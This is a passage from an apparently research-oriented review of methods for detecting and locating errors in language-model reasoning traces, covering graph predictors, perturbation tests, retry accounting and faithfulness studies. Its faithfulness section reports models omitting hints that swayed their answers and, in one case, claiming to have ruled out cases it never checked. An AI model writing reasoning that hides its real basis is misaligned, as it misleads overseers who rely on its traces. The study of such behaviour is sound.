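Since these are science questions, the figures may not hold for mathematics. The advantage over LCoT2Tree is small. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Banfi and colleagues repeated the test with 11 splits of the data, and CoT2Graph's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as large as its lead.

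In further tests on the same model, removing the arrows' types but keeping the arrows lowered accuracy to 66.1%, almost the same as for length alone. Hiding the inference type lowered it to 63.0%. The pattern of connections therefore added little by itself, and most of the benefit depended on labels that a language model had assigned by reading the text.

The predictor also transferred poorly. It had an average F1 of 50.0% over right and wrong answers, which is close to guessing, when trained on traces from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested on MiMo's. It reached only 51.5% even when Banfi and colleagues trained it on MiMo's own traces.

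CoT2Graph did better at choosing among five attempts at the same question, where it can't benefit from differences in difficulty between questions. On 600 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, its choices were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a reward model that scored the text of each attempt. The average attempt was right 43.2% of the time.

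A larger comparison suggests that elaborate graph methods have limited value for this purpose. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used 347,496 traces from six models. Their graphs linked segments of a trace and described each segment by the model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The best graph network had an AUROC of 0.659, and a simpler network that processed the segments in order had 0.653. A model that processed the trace as plain text scored slightly higher than both, at 0.672.

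### Why better models can have more tangled graphs

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) found in *Topology of Reasoning* that reasoning models have more complex graphs than ordinary ones, though one might expect the opposite if fewer failed branches are better.

Their graphs come from hidden states instead of written dependencies. They treat each line of a trace as a step, average the hidden states over the line, and use the standard K-means method to sort the lines from all the traces into 200 clusters. Each cluster is a node. One contained multiplications, for example, and another contained lines beginning with "Wait". An arrow runs from each line's cluster to the next line's cluster, so it shows only which kind of step came next.

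A trace has a cycle if it leaves a cluster and later returns. On AIME 2024, 93% of traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a cycle, compared with 33% for the ordinary Qwen model it was built from. The reasoning model's graphs also had larger diameters (the greatest shortest-path distance between two connected nodes). Minegishi and colleagues suggest that cycles and larger diameters help the model reason. But a longer trace has more chances to return to one of the 200 clusters, so some of the difference may be due to length. One of their models also had extra cycles because it kept switching between languages.

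These results are compatible with those of Feng and colleagues because the comparisons differ. A model that explores more may solve more problems overall, while its best attempts at any one problem are those that needed less exploration. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which broader exploration was associated with correct answers, but the final path to a correct answer was usually simpler.

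Other measures of shape show similar tendencies across many texts. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) used topological measures, which describe features such as clusters and loops. These measures explained about 24% of the variation in a score of trace quality, compared with 6% for ordinary graph measures. After correcting for the number of measures used, the figures were 11% and 3%. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) proposes that better reasoning has simpler topology, but explicitly doesn't offer this as a test of an individual text.

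The patterns may also change with new models. Jiang and colleagues expect structure to become less informative as models produce better-organised traces. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that a recent model, Astra, had much narrower trees than the other models in the study, with far fewer nodes but similar depth.

### Why predicting a failure does not locate the error

Banfi and colleagues also trained a graph network to reproduce GPT-5 Mini's labels for individual steps. It correctly identified 66.5% of redundant steps and 65.2% of relevant ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between those two labels. But it identified only 7.9% of hallucinated steps and 7.0% of partly hallucinated ones. The paper uses "hallucinated" for an error within a step, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim, so these are close to native errors.

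This negative result is the most important one for locating errors, and there is a simple reason for it. Redundancy is a relation between steps, so it can show up in the arrows. A slip in arithmetic need not change the arrows at all. Compare these two solutions:

- 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18
- 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16

Without their text, the two graphs are identical, so any predictor that sees only the graph must give both solutions the same score, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. It can still do better than chance across many traces, because a model in difficulty often repeats steps or starts again, and this shows in the graph. An error that the model doesn't detect leaves no such signs.

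Predicting whether an answer is wrong is more useful for deciding which traces to check first than for locating the error. Traces from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 62 steps on GPQA, and even a perfect prediction wouldn't narrow down which step made the answer wrong.

The shape of a graph can give at most a rough idea of how early a trace goes wrong. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) built graphs of the claims in solutions to logic puzzles. They found the false claims by checking every claim with a program, not from the graph's shape. Their efficiency score is high when the paths through the graph concentrate on a few claims. In traces with higher scores, the claims were more accurate and the first false claim came deeper in the graph.

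### What an explanation of the predictor explains

Both Jiang and colleagues and Banfi and colleagues used a method called GNNExplainer to see which parts of a graph their predictors relied on. In Banfi and colleagues' version, each node gets a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and a mask near 0 hides the node. The method looks for the masks that minimise

L(f(G ⊙ m), ŷ) + λ₁ (sum of mᵢ) + λ₂ H(m).

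Here f is the predictor, G ⊙ m is the masked graph, and ŷ is the predictor's output for the full graph. L is large if masking changes that output. The second term favours hiding as many nodes as possible, and the third pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The few nodes left visible are enough to produce the same output.

In traces that the predictor correctly identified as right, these nodes were mostly in the first 20 to 25% of the steps, where the model was setting up the problem and planning. In traces it correctly identified as wrong, they were nearer the middle and often had many incoming arrows, because they combined several lines of work.

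The combining steps did not necessarily cause the failures. The formula contains neither the language model nor the correct answer, and the method would explain a mistaken verdict in the same way as a correct one. Suppose a model miscalculates in line 3, gets confusing results and writes a long summary in line 40. If the predictor has learned that such summaries usually precede wrong answers, the method would highlight line 40. Banfi and colleagues state that their results explain the predictor, not the language model, and don't show that the highlighted steps cause errors.

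The explanation may not describe the predictor accurately. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) tests this by comparing the predictions an explanation gives with the network's own. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared eight explanation methods and found that they did poorly on graphs where the true explanation was a larger structure.

To find out whether a highlighted step caused a failure, a researcher would have to change the step and let the language model continue, as Feng and colleagues did with failed branches. Examining the model's internal computation, for example with an attribution graph, is a separate task.

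## Wrong plans carried out with correct arithmetic

A calculator can catch an arithmetic slip that leaves the shape of the graph unchanged, but a wrong plan can pass both the calculator and a check of the graph's shape. For example, LLaMA-2-7B-chat answered the egg problem with 16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but the first multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, and the correct answer is $18. The graph also looks normal because the solution uses every number in the question, each step after the first uses the previous result, and a backward search from 82 reaches every line. The last line also gives an amount of money, as the question asks.

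The same four lines would correctly solve a different problem, in which a farmer has 16 hens that lay 3 eggs each, eats 3 of the eggs, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. That farmer makes $82. A checker given only the trace must give the same verdict on both problems, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Misreading the question has the same effect. A model that interprets the question as asking for Janet's weekly earnings might correctly calculate 9 × 2 × 7 = 126. A misreading can be hard to distinguish from a wrong plan. For example, LLaMA-2 may have multiplied 16 by 3 because it misread the 3 as the number of ducks.

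A person who reads the question can see the mistake in the first line, and a model judge might too. Checking units would also catch it, since multiplying eggs by eggs doesn't give a number of eggs. But a unit check would miss the mistake in 16 + 3 − 4 = 15, where the model adds the eaten eggs instead of subtracting them.

### A detector without a judge

Hegde tested how well a program could detect LLaMA-2's wrong GSM8K answers without a reference solution or a model judge. The detector uses four signals from the equation chain and the question:

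- **Equation validity:** the share of the equations that SymPy confirms.
- **Value overlap:** how closely the numbers in the trace match those in the question.
- **Goal engagement:** whether the trace ever calculates the quantity the question asks for, judging by its units and the wording of the final sentence.
- **Coherence:** whether each step uses only numbers from the question or from earlier steps.

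Two standard classifiers combine these signals with statistics about the words in the trace. They learn from traces with known outcomes and estimate the probability that an answer is wrong. The egg solution scored 0.581, below the threshold of 0.683, so the detector didn't flag it.

Hegde attributes the detector's modest AUROC of 0.741 to the traces, because 67.1% of the wrong first attempts contained no false equation. Some of these attempts were incomplete or had little to do with the question. Wrong plans made up 23.8% of all failures and misread questions another 23.7%, while calculation errors within a good plan made up only 12.7%. Rules assigned these types, so the split between wrong plans and misreadings is approximate.

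On the test questions, the detector flagged 28% of traces with a misread question and 12% of those with a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of correct traces. The gap between 12% and 18.3% may be due to chance, since the detector flagged only about 22 traces with wrong plans. Still, it clearly didn't help find wrong plans. A richer classifier would probably not do much better with the same signals, though Hegde doesn't claim that every method without a reference solution must fail.

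### Changing one number in the question

Software testers have a way to check a program when they don't know the right output. In metamorphic testing, they change the input and check whether the output changes as it should. Hegde applies this idea to a single trace:

1. Turn the trace into a straight-line program by replacing its numbers with variables.
2. Change one number in the question.
3. Run the program with the new number.
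4. Ask the language model the changed question once.
5. Compare the two answers. If they agree, the test supports the trace. Otherwise, it refutes the trace.

The program from the wrong egg solution multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, subtracts the eggs eaten and the eggs baked, and multiplies the result by the price. If the price rises from $2 to $5, the result before the last step is still 41, and the program returns 5 × 41 = 205. If the ducks lay 32 eggs instead of 16, the program calculates 32 × 3 = 96, 96 − 3 = 93, 93 − 4 = 89 and 2 × 89 = 178. LLaMA-2 gave different answers to both changed questions:

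| Change | Program's answer | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price from $2 to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs laid from 16 to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

Both tests correctly refute the trace, but the model's new answers are also wrong, so the tests would have refuted a correct trace too. The program from the correct solution, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, returns 45 and 50, which don't match the model's answers either.

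The test can change a number only if it appears exactly once in the question and at least one of the model's attempts uses it. The new value can't equal another number in the question, so the price can't become $3. The changed question must make sense, which rules out 2.5 ducks or a negative number of eggs. At least one attempt's program must also give a different answer after the change.

These conditions held for 937 of the 1,319 test questions (71.0%). The model's first attempt had a readable answer for 847 of them.

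### Support is better evidence than refutation

These are the results for the 847 traces:

| Verdict | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6 |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1 |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6 |

A trace that passed the test was about twice as likely to be correct as the average trace. Refutation is weaker evidence, because the test refuted 45.5% of correct traces as well as 83.6% of wrong ones.

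Support was stronger evidence that a trace was correct than refutation was that it was wrong. Correct traces were 3.32 times as likely as wrong ones to be supported, while wrong traces were only 1.84 times as likely as correct ones to be refuted. A trace normally passes only if the program describes the model's procedure and the model follows that procedure again. Either condition can fail, and LLaMA-2 answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly.

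Hegde also checked the programs on their own, using the calculations in GSM8K's reference solutions to work out the right answers to changed questions. Programs from correct traces gave the right answer 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for wrong traces. Some failures among correct traces probably come from matching numbers by value, which can confuse 9 eggs with a price of $9.

A trace with an arithmetic error can also produce a correct program. Suppose a solution contains the steps 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16. Its program recomputes the subtraction and gets 9, so when the price changes from $2 to $5, it returns 45. If the model also answers 45, which is correct, the match would support the faulty trace. It is therefore better to check the original equations as well.

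The test did help with errors that leave the arithmetic intact:

| Type of failure | Share of training failures (%) | Test traces refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | 23.8 | 140 of 180 |
| Misread question | 23.7 | 157 of 185 |
| Calculation error in a good plan | 12.7 | 69 of 83 |
| Missing intermediate result | 10.7 | 47 of 56 |
| Algebra set up but not solved | 8.8 | 27 of 28 |
| No clear type | 8.2 | 33 of 35 |
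| No engagement with the question | 6.8 | None testable |
| Text cut off | 5.2 | 11 of 12 |

Wrong plans had the highest miss rate, with 40 of 180 passing the test. The test checks whether the model follows the same procedure twice, so a wrong procedure can pass if the model repeats it. If LLaMA-2 had multiplied 16 by 3 again after the price change, it would have answered 205, and the wrong trace would have passed.

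Averaging the detector's score with the test's result raised the AUROC on these questions from 0.740 to 0.773. Hegde treats this gain as exploratory, having already looked at the test set when considering how to weight the two.

### When a flag is worth a retry

A common way to use a detector is to have the model retry each flagged question and keep the second answer. This can correct wrong answers, but it can also replace correct answers with wrong ones.

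Suppose a detector flags N answers with precision π, so πN of them are wrong and (1 − π)N are right. Let R be the share of the flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of the flagged right answers that it damages. The expected gain is πNR and the expected loss is (1 − π)ND, so the number of correct answers changes by

Δ = N(πR − (1 − π)D).

Retrying helps when πR > (1 − π)D. Adding πD to both sides gives π(R + D) > D, and therefore

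π > D/(R + D).

For example, suppose a detector flags 100 answers, of which 80 are wrong. If retries repair a quarter of the wrong answers and damage half of the right ones, they gain 20 correct answers and lose 10. At these rates, retries produce a net gain if the detector's precision exceeds 0.5/(0.25 + 0.5), or about 67%. If retries repaired only a tenth of the wrong answers, they would gain 8 and lose 10, and the required precision would be about 83%.

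*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) derives the same rule for financial questions, counting the facts that an answer must contain instead of whole answers.

Retrying LLaMA-2's flagged answers could help only if the detector was very precise. Of the 540 answers it flagged, 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong ones (R = 12.3%) and damaged 50 of the right ones (D = 74.6%), for a net gain of 8 correct answers. At these rates, retries produce a net gain only when the detector's precision is above 85.9%, and it was 87.6%. If R and D stayed the same, retrying 540 random questions would cause a net loss of about 64 correct answers, because only 72% of the model's first answers were wrong.

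Hegde also tried using the perturbation test to choose between the first answer and the retry. The best version got 382 questions right, compared with 367 for the first attempts alone, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.091).

### Why perfect detection would recover only 66 answers

A perfect detector would never flag a correct answer, so retries would do no damage. With the same 540 retries and the same repair rate, the model would correct about 66 answers (540 × 0.123), raising accuracy from 27.8% to about 32.8%. Even if it retried all 952 wrong answers, it would correct only about 117.

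These are estimates, since the repair rate might change when the detector finds different kinds of error. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would also give a net gain of about 66. Beyond that, repair has much more room to improve than detection, whose precision is already 87.6%.

For these retries, the model received worked examples chosen to suit the diagnosed type of failure. This repaired 18.5% of failures on the training questions, compared with 15.1% for retries without a diagnosis. On the test questions, the classifier that supplied the diagnosis was right only 59% of the time.

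Hegde argues that most failures leave nothing to repair. Only 32.9% contained a false equation that the program could locate, and in about half of those, the false equation was the first step. So at most 16% of failures had correct steps before the first false equation. In the rest, a retry is a new attempt at a question the model has just got wrong.

This argument probably understates how much work is worth keeping. A solution that computes 16 − 3 = 13 and then 13 × 2 = 26 leaves out the muffins, but its first line could begin a correct solution. The 16% estimate excludes such traces because they contain no false equation. A dependency graph might help if a judge could find the step where the plan goes wrong, since the model could then keep the steps that don't depend on it.

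Better error detection can't make the repair itself safer. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), a process reward model was good at telling right GSM8K solutions from wrong ones, but repairs still damaged some of the right ones.

Detection matters more when the repair is easy. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) flags claims about molecular formulas and gives the model the correct reference value for each one. Repairs then succeed 97% of the time, so the main limit is the detector, which finds only 82% of the errors. New mathematical problems usually come without a reference value.

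### Retries with stronger models

The retry condition is simple accounting, so it applies to any model, but the values of R and D carry over less easily. A damage rate of 74.6% is what one might expect when a model that gets 28% of questions right starts again from scratch. A stronger model should reproduce more of its correct answers.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models criticise and revise all their answers without outside help. Their results make it possible to calculate R and D for BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Every answer gets a revision, so the precision is just the share of first answers that are wrong. All figures are in per cent:

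| Model and questions | First answers wrong | R | D | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | 65.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-ended | 64.7 | 21.8 | 6.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended | 19.1 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 fell just short of its break-even point, and its accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 34.5%. Gemini 3 Pro corrected an even smaller share of its errors than LLaMA-2 did, but it made so few correct answers wrong that revising every answer still raised its accuracy. These rates aren't directly comparable with Hegde's, because the questions aren't purely mathematical and the models revised their answers instead of starting again.

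In *BiVerify*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a method that checks each solution in two directions. On 170 competition mathematics problems, with models from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families, its average accuracy was 13.5 points higher than that of the best existing method tested. Checking in both directions also corrected more wrong answers than checking in either direction alone, without changing many more correct answers to wrong ones.

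BiVerify first works backward from the answer to see whether it fits the conditions in the question. It then checks the main claims in the solution in order, using tools such as SymPy for exact calculations. The backward check could expose LLaMA-2's mistake, because earning $82 at $2 an egg means selling 41 eggs, and the ducks laid only 16. It wouldn't catch every wrong plan. A solution that leaves out the eggs used for muffins gives $26, which means selling 13 eggs, and that seems possible unless the checker accounts for the muffins.

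Checking the answer can also miss an incomplete solution. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a solution that finds two roots of an equation but overlooks another. Both roots satisfy the equation when substituted into it. The paper's method adds and checks a separate claim that the solution has found all the roots.

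### The errors stronger models make

Several studies suggest that wrong plans and misreadings remain common in stronger models, although they define these errors differently. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, classified 583 wrong solutions to MATH problems by Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model. A solution could have more than one type of error:

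| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 |
| Understanding the problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 |
| Knowledge of mathematical concepts | 32 |
| Other | 52 |

Only 18 errors were explicitly poor choices of strategy. The most common specific error, with 77 cases, was applying a theorem when its conditions didn't hold or mishandling its conclusion. Another 69 were misreadings of figures, tables or graphs, and we can infer little from these about ordinary word problems.

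Reasoning models can also make mistakes when the mathematics is embedded in a story. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote AIME problems as realistic scenarios. GPT-5 classified the errors of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and attributed about 80% to setting up the wrong mathematical problem. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 failed to infer that a limit of six rotations a minute means each rotation takes at least 10 seconds.

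The 80% figure covers only problems that the models had solved in their original form. Those solutions showed that the models could do the mathematics, so set-up errors were more likely to dominate. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that set-up isn't the main difficulty on simpler benchmarks such as GSM8K.

Sometimes a model interprets a condition correctly and then overrides it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed a familiar puzzle about breeding rabbits by making the rabbits permanently infertile. The number of rabbits should then stay the same, but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence. The altered assumption appears in the trace, so a checker could find this kind of error by comparing the trace's assumptions with the question.

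Models also still make arithmetic errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that leading models became much less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. Misaligned digits and failed carries explained 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Equation checkers are well suited to finding these mistakes.

### The perturbation test with stronger models

Hegde expects a stronger model to cause fewer false refutations, because it would answer more of the changed questions correctly, but didn't test this. The size of the change could also matter. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the small numbers in GSM8K problems with numbers up to the millions. They had GPT-4o turn each wrong solution into a Python program, then ran it. If the program gave the right answer, the solution had only a calculation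 or copying error; otherwise, its logic was wrong.

The rate of logical errors rose by up to 14 percentage points with larger numbers, even though the problems required the same steps. A perturbation test that uses much larger numbers could therefore change the model's plan and reject a sound trace. GPT-4o showed almost no increase, so this problem may matter less for stronger models.

Repeated mistakes could become a bigger problem as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question in a set of science and trivia questions. In larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but errors that the model repeated every time were about as common or slightly more common. If misreadings of mathematical problems follow the same pattern, a growing share of the remaining errors would pass the perturbation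 test.

Asking a different model the changed question might help. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always made the same error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. But the models could disagree because the second one made a mistake, so this version of the test would also require measuring the rate of false refutations.

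## Whether the written steps show how the model reached its answer

A graph of the egg solution can support the claim that the $18 follows from the 9 eggs and the price of $2, which anyone can check by reading the solution. It can also support the claim that the model reached $18 by working out the 9 and then multiplying. This second claim could be false even if the solution is flawless, because the model may have memorised the answer to a well-known problem and written suitable steps around it.

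Checking steps, tracing errors and finding unused work require only that the graph correctly represent the written solution, but explaining why the model went wrong requires that the written steps show how the model reached its answer.

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* takes the cautious position that one should judge the graph "as an output artifact, not the model's hidden reasoning process". By this standard, a graph is good if its steps are meaningful and correct and its arrows mark direct dependencies, whether it came with the answer or someone drew it afterwards. But a graph judged this way can't show a developer what to change in the model, or show that the model would have answered correctly if one step had been different.

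The graph can still help locate errors. In the paper's test, Llama-3.1-70B received the correct graph for questions that combine several facts. For each set of answers to a node's premises, the model answered the node ten times, and the level of agreement among those ten answers served as its confidence. When the final answer was wrong, the node with the lowest confidence was the original error 70% of the time. However, each graph had only a few nodes, so a random guess would often have been right too. The test also located errors in new answers that the model gave node by node, which is easier than finding them in an existing trace.

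### Influences that the trace leaves out

Researchers can't directly observe how a model reached its answer, so they usually test whether a trace is faithful by looking for behaviour it doesn't explain. A common method is to ask a question with and without a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is A", and select the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. A faithful trace should mention the hint in those cases. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint this way and reports that the share of such cases in which the trace mentioned the hint was often below 20%.

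*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates the thinking text from the visible answer. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download), misleading hints influenced 10,506 answers. Only the thinking mentioned the hint in 55.4% of these cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. Overall, the thinking mentioned the hint about 88% of the time, and the answer about 33%. The 88% figure looks much better than the earlier result, but the studies used different models and may have counted different things as a mention. The gap between the thinking and the answer is a good reason to build graphs from the full thinking text where possible.

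These rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary mathematical traces are unfaithful. A model can adopt a hinted answer without any calculation, and most mathematical problems contain nothing like a hint. The closest equivalent is a memorised answer, which Mang and colleagues suspected was the source of many miracle steps. The model is more likely to rely on its text when an unfamiliar problem needs a long calculation. As Merck (2025) points out in *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, traces let models solve problems that are too hard for the computation that produces a single token. In such cases, writing down intermediate results is part of how the model solves the problem, although some of the steps may still contribute nothing to the answer.

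### Illogical steps with right answers

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces without planting hints or errors. They first asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". Models sometimes said no to both and gave a different plausible argument each time. By a strict criterion, this happened in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The questions tested factual knowledge, so part of the inconsistency may come from recalling different facts each time.

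Their second test used 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. They kept only traces with correct answers and had a model pick out the steps that the written argument depended on. Among these, they looked for clearly illogical steps that the trace presented as sound, and they reviewed the flagged steps by hand.

One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, correctly answered n = 1. It tried a single set of values for n = 2 and, when these failed, claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and ruled out every n from 2 upward.

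The failed example doesn't justify the answer, so something else probably produced it. The model may have recalled the answer or relied on how such problems usually turn out, and n = 1 is also a natural guess. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues take such judgements as a sign that models are aware of these errors, but a model could also miss a gap while writing and notice it on review, as people do.

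Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers. The shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When models made new attempts at problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the attempts contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

A careful step checker can catch this kind of unfaithfulness because the written step is invalid however the model reached its answer. It can't detect when a model has memorised the answer and written a valid solution to fit it. This is why Arcuschin and colleagues consider traces more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

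### Hiding the mathematics from the model

A more direct test is to interfere with the text and see whether the answer changes. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens. Masking blocks attention to chosen tokens, so the model continues as if they weren't there.

Saha and colleagues masked every mathematical expression that their KisMATH graphs had picked out in a solution. They then measured the model's uncertainty about the first token of the answer by its entropy,

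H = −(sum of p(v) log p(v) over all possible tokens v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain. It rose for all 15 open-weight models they tested, including these three:

| Model | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, masked | MATH500, normal | MATH500, masked | AIME, normal | AIME, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 3.23 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 0.05 | 1.56 |
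| Qwen 3 32B | 0.002 | 1.02 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0002 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The models clearly use the expressions, but this doesn't show that they follow the arrows. A solution usually states its result just before the answer, as in "9 × 2 = 18. Answer: 18". Masking the expressions hides the first 18, so the model can no longer copy it, and its uncertainty would rise even if it had ignored every earlier step.

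Saha and colleagues also masked only the expressions along single paths from the question to the answer, and uncertainty rose again. In another test, models gave higher probabilities to the tokens on these paths than to random tokens elsewhere in the same solution. They see this as a hint that models represent something like the graph internally. However, the random tokens came from outside the graph's expressions, so many were ordinary words. The number after "9 × 2 =" is easier to predict than the next word of a sentence, which can continue in many ways, so the difference could arise without any internal graph.

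The words mattered more on harder problems. On GSM8K, hiding the mathematics changed the first token of the answer 70.9% of the time, compared with 10.3% for hiding everything else. On MATH500 and AIME, where more of the argument is in words, there was no clear difference between the two for most models.

The biggest limitation is that o3 wrote all the solutions. The experiments show how 15 other models read those solutions, which is weak evidence about how any of the 15 reaches its own answers.

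### Measuring the influence of one sentence on another

*Thought Anchors* studies a model's own traces. The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They examined one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten MATH problems, and the traces averaged 144 sentences.

One method masks a single sentence and measures how much the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence. This is meant to capture the direct effect of one sentence on another. The other method resamples: the model continues the trace 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. The influence of sentence A on a later sentence B is then

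P(B appears, given A) − P(B appears, given a different sentence in place of A).

A sentence counts as appearing if a continuation contains one with a similar meaning.

This influence can be small even when B depends completely on A. Suppose a trace of the egg problem contains 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and then 9 × 2 = 18, which uses the 9 as a premise. If the model writes something else in place of the first equation, it will probably work out the 9 a sentence later and still reach the second equation. The second equation might appear in 95% of continuations with the first and 90% without it, so the influence would be only 0.05.

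This helps explain why plans and expressions of doubt had more effect on the final answer than calculations did. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three. Its chance of success fell until sentence 13, where it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal. This sharply raised the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. The calculations that followed were necessary, but the plan had already made them likely.

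The two methods' scores agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart (1 would be perfect agreement). Some disagreement is expected, because resampling also captures indirect effects. But masking is also a problem, because the model was never trained on text with gaps like these. *Thought Anchors* assumes that this causes no serious trouble and lists the unfamiliar input among its limitations. Saha and colleagues cite that assumption as a claim the paper makes.

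### Why masking scores don't match the written arrows

Lee and colleagues tested whether masking scores could predict the arrows in their ReasoningFlow graphs. They used traces from QwQ-32B and the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B on AIME and GPQA. High scores predicted arrows better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the few steps just before it.

Errors in the graph explain only part of this mismatch. Lee and colleagues checked 30 pairs of steps that had extremely high masking scores but no arrow in the graph. The graph was wrong to omit the arrow in about 23% of them. In the rest, the two steps were clearly unconnected or linked only indirectly through other steps.

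Lee and colleagues conclude that causal dependencies inside the model don't match the structure of the text. If so, the text may be unfaithful, meaning that the model writes that one step follows from another but computes it from something else. Alternatively, masking may be too crude to detect the dependencies that matter.

Three things favour the second explanation. First, traces repeat results, so masking a step often leaves its result visible elsewhere. In the seven-step egg solution, masking step 3 may hardly affect the multiplication in step 6, because the 9 is still visible in step 4. The score for the arrow from step 3 to step 6 would then be low even if the model followed its written steps exactly.

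Masking scores also reflect changes in wording. Hiding the previous sentence can affect a pronoun, symbol or linking word in the next one, even if the mathematics is the same. This would give neighbouring sentences high scores and could explain why distance predicted the arrows about as well.

Finally, other methods find the written structure inside models. Lee and colleagues cite a study of artificial logic problems in which a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers (hidden states), recovered the correct inference arrows. A model may therefore contain this information even when masking scores are weak, though the probe result doesn't prove that the model used it.

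The comparison therefore gives little reason to call the traces unfaithful, but it shows that masking scores are a poor substitute for reading the text when building a dependency graph. Changing the premise would be a better test of a single arrow. If someone replaces the 9 with an 8 wherever it appears and the model then writes 8 × 2 = 16, the multiplication uses the written number.

### Resampling to find where a solution was lost

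Resampling can also locate the point where a trace went wrong. The researcher cuts a wrong trace at various steps, lets the model continue many times from each cut, and records how often it reaches the right answer. A sharp drop from one cut to the next suggests that something went wrong between them.

This is expensive. With 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs 14,400. Merck needs only about 100 for the whole trace by assuming that the chance of success drops once, at some unknown sentence τ:

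- before τ, the chance is p₁, probably between 25% and 75%
- from τ on, the chance is p₂, probably around 5%

After each continuation, the program updates its estimate of τ and samples next wherever it expects to learn the most.

In one of the ten wrong traces that Merck examined, the model was counting how often the digit 4 occurs. The success rate dropped at a sentence saying that the final digits run from 1 to 8, "so 4 doesn't appear". The model wrote this obviously false statement in about a quarter of its attempts at that point. The trace about binary digits showed no clear drop, because the model switched back and forth between two interpretations of the question. In a third trace, many continuations failed because they reached the token limit, so a low success rate doesn't always indicate a mistake.

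Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, use a definition that allows the chance of success to rise and fall. Let Vₜ be the chance of reaching the right answer from step t. The best chance still to come is

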